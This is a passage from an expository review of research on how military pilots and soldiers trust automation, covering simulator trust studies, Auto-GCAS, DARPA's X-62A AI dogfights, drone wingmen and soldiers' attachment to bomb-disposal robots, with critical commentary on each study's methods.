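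In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) collected trust ratings from people flying an F-16 simulator. Both work for CAE, a company that sells military training and simulators. Half of their 28 participants were military pilots, and the other half had almost no flying experience. Each flew four missions with four uncrewed wingmen against enemy air defences. In each mission, software scored how likely each of five radar contacts was to be a real target rather than a decoy, and participants learned after each decision whether they had been right.

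Trust ratings averaged 3.8 in the two missions where the software was mostly accurate and 2.4 in the two where it was mostly inaccurate. The averages were weighted toward ratings made soon after participants learned the truth about a contact. They therefore show that people trust a machine less after learning it was wrong. In combat, crews may not learn of an error until hours later, if at all.

Scielzo and Lin also conclude that the software's accuracy early in a mission set people's trust for the rest of it. But they compared averages for whole missions, which can hide a change halfway through. Their text is also inconsistent with their table about when the software was accurate in two of the four missions.

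The ratings did not significantly predict performance, but scores on Schaefer's scale, which participants filled in after each mission, did (a correlation of 0.41 with correctly identifying contacts). When the software was inaccurate, participants trusted it less and also made more mistakes, so trust and performance would be correlated even if trust had no effect on performance.

With enough ratings, researchers can model how trust changes over time. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, had 51 people supervise simulated robots searching for survivors and report each rise or fall in their trust in steps of 5 percentage points. The core of their model is:

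*next trust = A × current trust + B × recent performance + G*

Recent performance is how fast the robots have lately found survivors, compared with a benchmark based on their average rate so far. *A*, *B* and *G* are numbers fitted to the data. When *A* is close to 1, trust mostly carries over from one moment to the next. Williams and colleagues fitted separate numbers for good and bad spells so the model could represent people who lose trust faster than they gain it.

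The researchers sorted people into three groups. About 59% were "ambivalent", 33% were "pessimistic" (quick to lose trust and slow to regain it) and 8% were "optimistic". The optimistic group had only about four people. The pessimistic label is also doubtful, because *B* was negative for that group in both good and bad spells, so better performance lowered their trust. The equation may be missing something about how these people judged the robots.

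Williams and colleagues hope that a machine could use such a model to estimate a supervisor's trust while asking less often, since frequent questions can disrupt the work. Their simulation paused if someone went 45 seconds without reporting their trust, but a real mission cannot pause. Even a perfect model would predict only the trust that people report.

### Counting what people do

Behaviour is closer to what a commander needs to know, and software can log it without interrupting anyone. Ranes and colleagues list five behavioural measures that an earlier Army review recommended for aeromedical work. The last column gives examples of other explanations for the same behaviour.

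| Measure | What testers record | What can fool it |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | The person hands over a task they could do by hand | The task is tedious |
| Compliance | The person follows the machine's recommendation | They are too busy to check it, or had already reached the same answer |
| Intervention | The person overrides the machine or takes manual control | They want practice, or are very sure of their own skill |
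| Reliance, in a narrow sense | The person leaves the machine alone, even when it makes mistakes | They have forgotten it is on, or have no time to step in |
| Response time | How long the person takes to act on a prompt or alert | They are tired, or the decision is hard |

Testers have to interpret all of these measures. *Teammates Instead of Tools*, an experiment on teams supervising drones, treated pictures that operators took by hand as a sign of distrust in the drones. But an operator might also take a picture out of boredom or to get a better angle. Zhou, Yin and colleagues try to reduce this guesswork in *Development of a Real-Time Trust/Distrust Metric Using Interactive Hybrid Cognitive Task Analysis*. They first map what each member of a drone crew does and when the members interact, then look for actions that a change in trust should affect.

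Hartzler and colleagues treated accepting a suggestion unread as high trust, reading it first as moderately low trust, and rejecting it unread as very low trust. However, someone with time to spare may read every suggestion even from a machine they trust, and Hartzler and colleagues suspect that people read so many because the task was too easy. The decisions people made after reading are more informative. People accepted 71% of the good suggestions and 26% of the poor ones, so they could partly tell the two apart.

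### The Army aviators

The Army study by Ranes and colleagues, published in November 2025, compared questionnaire responses with behaviour. Its 17 aviators averaged 39 years old and had about 2,190 flight hours each on average. Each completed four trials of about five minutes on a desktop simulator, tracking a target, managing resources, monitoring systems and handling communications all at once.

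The aviators could switch on automation for any task whenever they liked, and Ranes and colleagues counted doing so as delegation. When an aviator's performance dropped too low, a prompt suggested automation, and if the aviator then switched it on, that counted as compliance. The automation was 90% reliable in two trials and 70% in the other two. The aviators filled in the six-item propensity scale before the trials, rated their workload during them, and filled in the Jian checklist after each one.

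Stated trust was not linked to any of the three measures of behaviour: whether aviators delegated a task, whether they followed a prompt, and how long they left the automation on. The link between the two trust scores was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047).

Delegation depended on the type of task. Seventeen aviators each completed four trials, so there were 68 opportunities to delegate each task. They delegated resource management 59 times and tracking 51 times, but communications only 25 times and system monitoring 24 times. Whether aviators complied with a prompt depended instead on workload, with ratings averaging 20.8 when they followed one and 15.9 when they did not.

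Task scores were 1.06 points higher on average for every additional 10 percentage points of time with the automation switched on. Perceived workload was no lower (p = 0.957), and Ranes and colleagues suggest this was because the aviators kept checking the automation. They recorded eye movements, which could help test this explanation, but left them out of the analysis.

The aviators also used the automation about as much when it was 70% reliable as when it was 90% reliable. Ranes and colleagues think the aviators may have considered both levels good enough. That could be sensible, since a mediocre automatic tracker may still outperform a person who is doing three other things. Alternatively, the aviators may not have noticed the difference in about ten minutes at each level. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to compare the automation's score on each task with the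 aviators' own score by hand.

The study's small sample limits the conclusions it can support about trust. Each aviator had only one propensity score, and a simple correlation among 17 people has to be stronger than about 0.48 to be statistically significant.

The task also limits what the study can show. Nobody was in danger, so the aviators were hardly vulnerable in the sense Lee and See's definition of trust requires. The researchers also made the automation less reliable by making it slower and less precise, not by having it give plainly wrong advice. The study therefore measured how readily aviators hand over work, but it provides little evidence of whether they would overrule a machine that had misidentified an aircraft.

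Ranes and colleagues also found that delegation contributed more than compliance to the total time the automation was on, which they attribute to the aviators' sense of control. But a prompt appeared only after performance had dropped, when less of the five minutes remained, so automation that aviators had switched on earlier had more time to run whether or not they felt more in control.

### Gaze, heartbeat and brain activity

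Sensors can monitor a crew continuously without the crew having to answer questions. This is especially attractive when someone supervises a machine from far away, because they have less information and have to rely on the machine more. *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* addresses this situation.

Gaze is most directly connected to reliance, since people who trust a machine tend to check it less. DARPA, the US military's research agency, used eye tracking as one measure of trust in its air combat programme. Scielzo and Lin describe a preliminary model by Gibbs and colleagues that classified operators' trust in the tornado experiment from their gaze. The model was trained on the operators' own 1-to-5 ratings, so any faults in those ratings carry over into it.

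Gaze can be a misleading measure of trust. A pilot may stop looking at the wingman's display because a missile is approaching, or stare at it because the layout is confusing. People can also look at a display without understanding it, as the Georgia Tech experiment with the ship-avoiding autopilot suggested.

Heart rate, breathing and brain activity are less direct measures of trust. Ranes and colleagues left such signals out of their analysis because they reflect arousal, which is closer to stress than to trust.

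Crowell and colleagues looked for bodily and behavioural signs of trust among the seven soldiers in the armoured vehicle simulator. They examined about 300 variables and found that trust in the machines correlated with heart rate, breathing, several brain signals, pupil size and the share of adjectives in soldiers' speech. But even if none of the 300 variables were related to trust, about 15 would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance. The researchers call their analysis exploratory and plan to vary trust deliberately in later studies to see which signals respond.

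In the F-16 experiment, the simulator's metal shell interfered with the wireless wristbands. Because of this and mistakes by the experimenters, only the pilots' heart data were usable. Their heart rates differed slightly between the 30 seconds before and the 30 seconds after they learned whether a decision had been right. On the logarithmic scale that Scielzo and Lin used, the average difference was about 0.02, while individual readings typically varied by about 0.28. Such a small effect can be statistically significant with many readings, but it is of little use for judging one pilot's trust at one moment. It might also reflect surprise or relief at the news.

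### Two hundred identifications

Testers can use these measures to judge whether a crew relies on the machine at the right times only if they also know when the machine was right. Suppose a machine labels 200 contacts as hostile or friendly and gets 180 right. The table shows how three invented crews respond. Its last row assumes that when a crew rejects a label, it chooses the opposite one.

| | Crew A | Crew B | Crew C |
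|---|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted, out of 180 | 180 | 162 | 162 |
| Wrong labels accepted, out of 20 | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| All labels accepted, out of 200 | 200 (100%) | 164 (82%) | 180 (90%) |
| Correct final answers, out of 200 | 180 (90%) | 180 (90%) | 164 (82%) |

Crew C accepts 90% of the right labels and 90% of the wrong ones. It could do as well by rejecting one label in ten at random, and it would get more answers right by accepting everything. Yet its overall acceptance rate looks like calibrated trust, because it matches the machine's 90% reliability. The time that the Army aviators left the automation on has the same weakness as a measure, because it shows how much they relied on the automation but not whether they did so at the right moments.

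Crew B can tell right labels from wrong ones, accepting 90% of the right ones and only 10% of the wrong ones. Crew A does not distinguish between them at all, but it gets as many correct answers as Crew B because the machine makes so few mistakes.

The choice between A and B therefore depends on how much harm each kind of error does. All 20 of Crew A's errors come from accepting wrong labels. Crew B accepts only two wrong labels but rejects 18 right ones. Crew B is better if accepting a wrong label does more harm than rejecting a right one, and Crew A is better if it does less.

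In practice, a crew that rejects a label may leave the contact unidentified while it looks for more evidence. Crew B would then have 162 correct answers, two wrong ones and 36 contacts still to resolve. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much time the crew has.

A reliable machine also gives testers few mistakes to study. Crew B accepted two of 20 wrong labels, but with so few cases, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 32%. Testers can plant extra mistakes, as Mercado's team did, but frequent mistakes may make a crew more suspicious than it would be in service. The test would then overstate how well the crew catches rare mistakes.

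## How pilots come to trust automation that flies

Since late 2014, US Air Force F-16 fighters have carried the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), software that takes the controls from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Most experiments on trust use simulators, where a mistake hurts nobody, but Auto-GCAS has let researchers talk to pilots whose lives may depend on it.

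Auto GCAS exists to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Lockheed Martin developed the system with the Air Force and NASA, and its web page *Auto GCAS* cites Air Force figures that attribute 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. Some pilots crash because they are disoriented or too absorbed in a target to notice the ground. Others pass out in a hard turn, which drains blood from the brain. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025) puts the average blackout at 12 seconds, followed by 15 seconds of recovery. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, so the software has to fly the aircraft itself.

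### When the software takes over

Auto-GCAS predicts a collision from the aircraft's position, its performance and a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, the software rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and then returns control to the pilot. The pilot can override the manoeuvre or switch the system off.

The engineers had to make the software act early enough for the aircraft to pull up, but not so early that it took the controls from a pilot who was flying low on purpose. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes how flight tests settled the timing. Pilots flew towards terrain in different conditions and pulled up when they reached their own comfort limit. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended.

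The engineers used these tests to work out a "nuisance budget", the time between the point where pilots no longer consider a takeover a nuisance and the last point where the hardest possible pull-up would still clear the ground. It was 1.5 seconds.

Earlier designers had set the limit as a height above the ground, which works poorly for fighters. An aircraft descending at 500 feet per second loses 750 feet in 1.5 seconds, while one descending at 50 feet per second loses only 75. Any fixed height would be dangerously low for the faster descent or needlessly high for the slower one.

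### Why preventing crashes came third

The engineers set three rules for the system, in order of priority: it must not harm the pilot or the aircraft, it must not get in the way of the mission, and it must prevent collisions.

This order makes sense, even for a safety system, because pilots can switch the system off. Its designers aimed to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of crash that had happened before. A more cautious version might pull up earlier and prevent all of them when switched on. But if its needless pull-ups led pilots to switch it off on 3% of flights, and those flights were as dangerous as the rest, it would prevent only 97%. In practice it would probably prevent even fewer, because pilots would be most tempted to switch it off for low flying, when they need it most.

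Pilots had resisted the idea of such a system from the start. Mark Ruddell, an engineer at the Air Force Safety Center, had worked with pilots for 18 years when Cremedas interviewed him for *Software Saves Lives* (2022). He recalled that pilots at safety meetings had gone from saying "I don't like the computer flying my airplane" to mentioning a friend the system would probably have saved.

Professional pride was also a factor. Some decision makers believed that good pilots don't crash and so don't need Auto-GCAS, according to Koltai, Ho and colleagues in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*. Combat systems often had higher funding priority than safety systems, so supporters presented Auto-GCAS as an improvement to both.

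### What fifteen test pilots thought

Koltai's team studied 15 experimental test pilots, aged 28 to 65, before Auto-GCAS entered service. All had flown with it, and they had worked with it for a median of two and a half years. In their account of the same case study, Lyons and colleagues conclude that the absence of false alarms did most to win the pilots' trust. Pilots said the system did not pull up sooner than they would have. They had also seen it work reliably in tests, and its pull-up matched the one they had learned in training.

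Pilots also said that their respect for the engineers and managers behind the system raised their trust in it before they had flown with it. They would rather hear about a new technology from a fellow pilot than from a manager or an engineer. Niedober (2014), who studied the engineers, credits the system's success partly to how well their culture fitted that of the test pilots.

Rumours reduced pilots' trust in Auto-GCAS. According to one, the system had failed to prevent a crash, but the aircraft did not have it. Some pilots believed they had flown with Auto-GCAS when they had flown with a different system, perhaps because several systems had similar names.

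Eleven of the pilots marked on a graph how much they had trusted the system and how capable they had thought it was, first for their early experience and then for a later point. They tended to begin by trusting it less than they thought it deserved, and later to trust it only slightly less than that. Koltai and colleagues interpret this as calibration, helped by the scepticism that test pilots learn in training. But the graph compared trust with the pilots' own opinion of the system's capability. A pilot who wrongly believed that the system prevented every crash, and trusted it completely, would have appeared perfectly calibrated. Koltai and colleagues also acknowledge that the pilots had helped to test the system, which may have biased them in its favour.

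Most of the pilots were comfortable with Auto-GCAS at level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the machine acts and then informs the person. They also thought younger pilots, and pilots from countries where people are more willing to conform, would accept such automation more easily. All 15 of the pilots who gave these views were born in the United States, so their view of foreign pilots is weak evidence.

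Some of their answers were early signs of misuse. Three of the 15 said that having the system would change how they flew, and one reported being more comfortable flying lower with it. Flying lower uses up some of the safety that the system adds. Others seemed open to disuse. They thought the system would help their colleagues but that they were too good to need it, though skill doesn't protect a pilot who has passed out.

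The pilots disagreed most about the chevrons, two arrowheads on the glass in front of the pilot that move towards each other as a collision approaches and meet when the software takes over. The chevrons let pilots anticipate the takeover or pull up first, but pilots could also use them to judge how low they can go. Pilots who test systems in development mostly wanted the chevrons off by default, while those who test systems for operational use mostly wanted them on. Koltai and colleagues suggest comparing how low pilots fly in a simulator with and without the chevrons. In the transparency experiments described earlier, the danger was that people would misread a display or be persuaded by it, but the chevrons might lead to riskier flying even though they are accurate and pilots understand them perfectly.

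### The first year in service

Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed operational F-16 pilots once Auto-GCAS was in use. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* reports that in the first year pilots generally liked the system and trusted it appropriately. Its reliable record, including the lives it had saved, raised their trust, but they kept a healthy scepticism.

When the system had a fault, pilots tended to blame the hardware, so they kept their trust in the software. That is reasonable when the hardware is to blame, but it could also lead them to miss a software fault. To the researchers' surprise, pilots did not think an activation harmed their reputations, so embarrassment is probably not a strong motive for switching the system off. The interviews also suggested that the chevrons could change how pilots fly, as the test pilots had feared.

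Ho and colleagues concluded that pilots' trust in the system was appropriate based on what the pilots said. Flight recordings would be better evidence, because they could show how often pilots switched the system off and whether pilots flew lower with it on.

### Counting the aircraft saved

The latest count comes from Tal Galaor, head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch, who said Auto-GCAS had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported the figures on December 2, along with his announcement that Israel would install the system on its F-16s. The count may be out of date, since the US Air Force had already credited the system with saving 12 F-16s by 2022.

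Cremedas reports that the Air Force Safety Center also counts three F-22 incidents between 2016 and 2021 as saves, while Lockheed Martin considered only one of them definite. An incident counts as a save only if someone judges that the pilot would not have recovered alone. A count of saves also leaves out any crashes that the system failed to prevent and any that happened while it was off.

In some cases, the software almost certainly saved the pilot. A student pilot training with the Arizona Air National Guard passed out during a high-speed manoeuvre, and the F-16 dived towards the ground. The software rolled it upright and began to pull up, and the student regained consciousness in time to pull harder. Air Force Reserve Command describes a later meeting at Edwards Air Force Base between a pilot the system had saved and the people who tested it. They met in an auditorium named after Major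 Aaron George, who died in a 2001 crash that the system could have prevented.

The US Navy's Super Hornet fighters have had a system that warns pilots about terrain but leaves them to recover the aircraft. In its budget request for 2026, the Navy wrote that an automatic system could have prevented several fatal crashes over the previous two decades. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy will begin installing one on its Super Hornets and Growlers.

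### AI dogfights with a safety pilot aboard

Auto-GCAS flies the aircraft for a few seconds in an emergency. In its Air Combat Evolution programme, DARPA wanted pilots to leave the flying to an AI throughout a dogfight while they managed the wider battle.

The programme began studying trust before it let an AI fly a jet. In 2021 DARPA described flights in an L-29 jet trainer at the University of Iowa, where sensors recorded the bodily responses of a pilot in the back seat. A safety pilot in the front seat made control movements that an AI had generated, so the AI seemed to the pilot in the back to be flying the jet. However, such responses reflect stress and effort as well as trust.

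In 2023, AI agents flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, against a crewed F-16 over Edwards Air Force Base. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the X-62A team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots on board could disengage the AI, but never had to during the dogfights.

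The lack of interventions suggests that the AI flew well, but it is weak evidence that pilots trusted it. A safety pilot might leave the switch alone because the AI is flying well, because they trust it, or because the test plan tells them to let it continue up to a set limit. There were also only 21 flights. Even if all of them had included a dogfight, a record of no interventions would be consistent with pilots needing to step in on as many as 13% of flights. The software also kept changing, so the early flights were partly tests of different software.

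The safety switch was also of limited use when the aircraft were closest together. An aircraft travelling at 1,200 miles per hour covers 2,000 feet in about 1.1 seconds, barely enough time to notice a bad turn and react. Safety at that range depended mainly on the gradual build-up and the distances the team had agreed to keep.

### Dividing a pilot's attention

A pilot who leaves the flying to software still has to check on it, and each check takes time from other work. In *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, Smith and Schnell (2026) tested a way to help pilots balance checking the software with their other work. DARPA partly funded the research through its Air Combat Evolution program.

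The pilots went through live air combat manoeuvres in an aircraft that autonomous agents appeared to control, while working on other tasks connected to the fight. They did this both with and without a new attention-calibration system, intended to help them watch the autonomy enough for safety and still have time for their other work. Smith and Schnell measured the pilots' gaze, head position, task performance, workload and trust.

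Pilots did better at their tasks, reported more trust and had a lower workload with the attention system. By contrast, the Army aviators in Ranes and colleagues' simulator did not feel that their workload fell when they used automation, perhaps because they kept checking it. Part of what they lacked may have been help deciding when to check.

More trust is an improvement only if the pilots previously trusted the autonomy too little. Better results on the other tasks are also ambiguous, because a pilot who stopped watching the aircraft altogether would have more time for them. The safety benefit depends on how quickly pilots notice an unsafe manoeuvre with and without the attention system, which trust levels and task scores do not show.

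### Three years with an optionally piloted aircraft

The Canadian company Ribbit fitted a two-seat light aircraft with software that could taxi, take off, cruise and land, with a safety pilot aboard or under supervision from the ground. Its crews collected about 200 hours of data between 2021 and 2023, in summer and winter and in strong crosswinds. For *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2025), Wang, Hou and colleagues later asked two of the test pilots and three engineers to review cockpit videos and flight data and estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much they had trusted the software at each moment.

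The participants also estimated a threshold, which is how much trust they needed before they would let the software carry on. In the model that Wang and colleagues used, a person takes over when the threshold rises above their trust. Suppose a pilot's trust stays at 0.7 for a whole flight, while the threshold is 0.3 on the taxiway, 0.6 during take-off and 0.8 in a gusty landing. The pilot takes over for the landing even though their trust has not changed. (These numbers are invented.)

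On the taxiway, the threshold for trust was low because the aircraft moved slowly and little could go wrong. Pilots still sometimes took over because the software accelerated and braked more gently than they liked. The engineers saw it performing as designed, and the pilots were acting out of impatience, not distrust.

During take-off, the threshold rose with speed, vibration, wind and the number of things to monitor. Pilots kept a hand over the switch that disengaged the software. If the nose dipped suddenly just after lift-off, their trust fell even when the movement was safe. The threshold rose fastest and highest during landing, when the aircraft has to lose energy close to the ground with little room to correct a mistake.

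Trust grew most in cruise, where the software always gave a smoother ride and held its course more precisely than the test pilot. Experience with ordinary autopilots probably helped, though it may also have led people to expect more. The exception was a test in which the aircraft rocked back and forth at increasing speed so engineers could measure its stability. Pilots accepted larger and faster movements when they flew the aircraft themselves, even though they knew the software had finer control. Being in control seems to have made rough motion easier to bear.

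The ratings are weak evidence for the model. Participants made them long after the flights and based them partly on when the pilots had disengaged the software, so it is unsurprising that the ratings matched the takeovers. Several of the study's authors also work for Ribbit. The distinction between trust and threshold is still useful because it explains how a pilot can take over more often without trusting the software any less.

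### One faulty drone among four

Pilots who command several drones may judge one by how another behaves. In laboratory studies, people who see one unreliable machine in a group sometimes lose trust in the reliable ones too, which researchers call the pull-down effect. Joseph Lyons and colleagues tested whether this happens to fighter pilots. Lyons also worked on the Auto-GCAS case study. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes the pilot experiment.

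Thirteen experienced fighter pilots, some of them retired, flew six scenarios in a cockpit simulator. In each, they watched four uncrewed wingmen for errors, reported any odd behaviour and chose one wingman to strike a ground target. Four scenarios included an unreliable wingman, and in the other two all four worked perfectly.

The faulty drone increased the pilots' workload but did not significantly lower their trust in the other drones. Pilots who trusted the drones more reported lower workload. The researchers also tried to help pilots judge each drone separately by giving the drones different names and suggesting that their capabilities differed, but this made no significant difference.

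Lyons cautioned that this was a single study with a small sample. With 13 people, a simple comparison of each person's ratings would miss a drop of half a standard deviation more than half the time, so a moderate pull-down effect could still exist. The pilots also knew they were supposed to look for errors. A busy pilot who notices only that something has gone wrong may not know which drone made the error.

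To calibrate their trust, pilots need to know what caused an error as well as which drone made it. Suppose one of four drones running the same software misidentifies a truck. If the software caused the error, the pilot should trust all four less. If a damaged camera caused it, the pilot has no reason to doubt the other three.

### When the machine does something unethical

Trust in these studies was mostly about competence. *The Complex Relationship of AI Ethics and Trust in Human–AI Teaming* instead interviewed 14 US Air Force pilots about how they would react if a machine teammate acted unethically.

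The pilots saw themselves as something like the parents of a machine that was still developing. They would feel responsible for its behaviour and might not lose trust in it if it acted unethically. Once they considered it mature, the same act would probably lower their trust. To trust it again, they would want to understand how it had reached its decision, though they doubted they could. They would also expect it to indicate that it was improving or planned to improve.

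These answers are predictions about an imagined teammate, and pilots might react differently to a real one that had just attacked civilians. The parental view gives pilots a good reason to accept responsibility, but it is a poor guide to how much they should rely on the machine. An immature machine that has made a dangerous choice may well make it again, even if the first time was forgivable. Machines also don't mature at a fixed age, because a software update can change their behaviour overnight.

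### From one job to many

The pilots in these studies could observe different things and had different ways to step in:

| Study | What pilots could observe | How they could step in |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-GCAS | The chevrons, then the pull-up | Pull up first, override it or switch it off |
| X-62A | The AI's flying, from on board | Disengage the AI |
| Optionally piloted aircraft | The flight data and, when aboard, the aircraft's motion | Disengage the software and fly by hand |
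| Four simulated drones | Each drone's behaviour | Report errors and choose which drone would strike |

In the real aircraft, a pilot aboard could feel what the machine was doing and take over the flying. Pilots won't be aboard an uncrewed wingman to take over. They will follow its behaviour mainly through displays and a data link, and may learn of a mistake only after it has done harm. The drone experiment is closest to that situation, but its pilots were in a simulator and one of their main tasks was to watch for errors.

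Auto-GCAS also has an unusually simple job. The ground doesn't move, pilots agree about when it is too close, and everyone can see whether the pull-up worked. The US Air Force's planned wingmen would do many jobs. Aviation Today's *Global Aviation Round-Up from Aircraft Value Intelligence (AVN)* (2026) lists carrying extra missiles, gathering intelligence, jamming radar and entering heavily defended airspace, perhaps with one pilot commanding a whole formation. In most of these jobs, an enemy will try to deceive the wingman, and its pilot may never find out whether it identified a contact correctly.

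Designers can still borrow some of the method. They can ask pilots in flight tests to set the limits for a takeover, choose manoeuvres that pilots recognise, and let pilots see the system work before they depend on it. This approach should work best for the wingman's own collision avoidance. An acceptable rate of false warnings is harder to set for target identification, because a pilot on a quiet patrol will tolerate far fewer than one who expects an attack.

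The case for letting Auto-GCAS act without permission does not apply to weapons, because a needless pull-up usually does little more than irritate the pilot, while the harm from a missile hitting an airliner is irreversible.

By 2022 Auto-GCAS had saved only about a dozen F-16s in eight years, on a fleet of hundreds, so most pilots must have based their trust in it on tests, videos and colleagues' stories. By contrast, they will see a wingman fly in formation almost every day but rarely see it identify an enemy in combat. The danger is that trust earned in the first task will spread to the second, even though a thousand faultless hours in formation are no evidence that the wingman can distinguish an airliner from a bomber. The drone experiment did not test for this, because it looked for distrust spreading between machines rather than trust spreading between one machine's functions. Squadrons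 could guard against misplaced trust by keeping a separate record for each function and showing it to pilots.

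## How soldiers trust and become attached to ground robots

Soldiers who work with a ground robot clean it, charge its batteries and sometimes sleep beside it, and some become attached to it, meaning they care what happens to it. Trusting the robot means expecting it to do its job. The difference matters to a commander because a team may leave a robot in the truck either out of distrust or to keep it safe.

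Soldiers can stay attached to a robot after they have lost any reason to trust it. Colin Angle, then chief executive of the robot maker iRobot, described soldiers who grieved for a bomb-disposal robot named Scooby Doo after an explosion destroyed it. It had completed 35 successful missions. Rothstein reported in *Soldiers bond with battlefield robots* that one soldier begged the repair technicians to fix it because it had saved his life. The wrecked robot could no longer do any job, so trust in it does not explain his request.

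Soldiers can also trust a robot without showing much attachment to it. An Army team leader told the researcher Julie Carpenter that he liked robots a lot, but for practical reasons. Without one, he would have to put on a bomb suit and walk up to the explosive device himself. He thought the newer models could handle most incidents in Iraq and Afghanistan.

### Interviews with 23 bomb-disposal specialists

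That team leader was one of 23 American bomb-disposal specialists whom Carpenter (2013) interviewed for the doctoral dissertation *The Quiet Professional*. The group consisted of 22 men and one woman, aged 22 to 49, with an average of 13 years' service. Fifteen were in the Army, five in the Air Force, two in the Navy and one in the Marine Corps. All had used remotely operated robots in the field. Carpenter excluded people who had worked only with drones or fully autonomous robots.

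Carpenter recruited the 23 participants in 2011 through social media, flyers and personal contacts, and paid each $35. She met nine of them in coffee shops and spoke to the other 14 over Skype. Each session lasted about an hour and included a short questionnaire followed by an interview of roughly 40 minutes. Carpenter and a colleague then coded the transcripts separately and compared their results, and two serving bomb-disposal specialists checked the findings.

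This method works well for learning how people think about robots, but poorly for measuring how common each view is. Many participants were recruited through other participants, so they may have held similar opinions. Carpenter also never watched them work, so she relied on what they remembered and were willing to tell her.

Every participant defined a robot on the questionnaire as a tool, device or machine, and gave similar answers at the end of the interview. But many also talked about robots as if they were pets, people or extensions of themselves. Carpenter calls this mixture the "Robot Accommodation Dilemma".

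### Fido, Elly and Danielle

One soldier called his robot Fido because he looked after it like a dog. Another talked to a robot named Elly to coax it along while it pulled explosives apart. Another team slept most nights in its truck with the robot in the aisle, and its youngest member named the robot Danielle so that he would have a woman to cuddle. After a bomb destroyed Danielle, the team voted on a name for the replacement. All the names in the dissertation are pseudonyms.

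The participants knew that much of this was a joke. A Navy team leader, Jed, said his younger team had named some of its robots, while an older team never thought of it. Several participants dismissed the idea that anyone could be emotionally attached to a robot.

Losing a robot still affected some of them. Ben, an Air Force sergeant, felt a certain loss when something happened to one, though nothing close to what he would feel for a wounded friend. Jed described anger, a little melancholy and relief that the bomb had hit the robot instead of his team. He was also angry because, without the robot, he was a step closer to having to leave the truck himself.

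### What operators handed over

The teams used robots to inspect suspicious objects, move them, pull them apart and place explosive charges beside them. Even when a robot could not finish the job, the team leader could look through its cameras to see what to expect before approaching in a bomb suit. Participants agreed that a robot should go instead of a person whenever possible.

They were less willing to let the robot act on its own. One participant, Omar, liked some automatic functions but did not want any to start without an order. He had told engineers that a robot that had flipped over should not right itself unless he told it to. That makes sense near a bomb, which an unexpected movement could set off.

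Operators trusted unreliable robots less. Sarah, an Army specialist, described losing the radio link for two or three seconds and then having to work out which way the robot was facing. Aaron, an Army sergeant, had seen robots suddenly start spinning in circles for no reason he could find. If his team felt anything towards their robots, he said, it was mostly "anger and frustration". Mino, in the Air Force, had so many problems with dead batteries and sudden swerves that he never had much confidence in his robot for a real emergency.

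The Army team leader considered an older model good enough for incidents at a fixed location in the United States, but too slow and bulky for Iraq or Afghanistan. A robot could also get stuck or tangle the line to an explosive charge. Someone then had to walk out and free it, which could expose that person to the danger the robot was supposed to remove. Insurgents sometimes also used bombs to lure disposal teams within range of a sniper.

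Soldiers may rely on a robot they don't trust when they have no better choice. Schroeder's *Soldiers on Reddit talk about relationships with their robots* quotes a commenter whose Marine unit had a robot that accelerated and steered unpredictably, and often drove itself into a ditch beside a suspected bomb. The unit could not afford a new one and had no one nearby to repair it quickly.

### The funeral at Taji

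The best-known story of attachment is the funeral of a robot called Boomer. In Sapiens's version, a bugler played "Taps", a soldier fired a 21-gun salute, and the troops had awarded Boomer a Purple Heart and a Bronze Star in 2013. ISPR's *How humans bond with robot colleagues* gives a similar account, set at a base an hour north of Baghdad.

An earlier and much shorter version comes from an anonymous Reddit comment, posted in September 2013 in a discussion of a news report about Carpenter's research. Schroeder covered the discussion the next day. The commenter wrote that some infantrymen they had worked with lost a MARCbot, a small remote-controlled scouting robot, and gave it the two medals and a full burial with a 21-gun salute at Taji, in Iraq. The comment, as quoted, doesn't mention a bugler or a robot called Boomer, and the commenter doesn't claim to have been at the funeral.

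The later account also differs from the comment by including members of an elite bomb-disposal unit among the mourners. Its date for the funeral, 2013, is probably the year of the comment, since American forces left Iraq at the end of 2011. The Christian Science Monitor's *For a fallen robot, a 21-gun salute* described such salutes as having been given to military robots in general, although the detailed accounts all seem to describe the one at Taji.

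The funeral may still have happened, because soldiers were already holding smaller ceremonies for robots. *Robots on the battlefield* (Armed Forces Journal, 2007) reports that they gave robots honorary promotions and "Purple Hearts". Macmillan (2010) describes a robot named Gordon that a roadside bomb destroyed within three months of its arrival in Iraq, and reports that soldiers sent many such robots home draped in American flags, with letters explaining how they were destroyed. In Armstrong's *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield*, a university news story, Carpenter recalls interviewees saying they had held a funeral for a robot.

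Mock ceremonies therefore seem to have been fairly common, but the account of a full military funeral comes from one anonymous person. We also can't tell from a ceremony what the people at it felt. The closest thing to a funeral in the interviews quoted in Carpenter's dissertation is a prank in which someone put up a sign at the base after a bomb destroyed a robot. The sign had the operator's name and a message, written as if from the robot, asking why he had killed it.

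### The colonel who stopped a test

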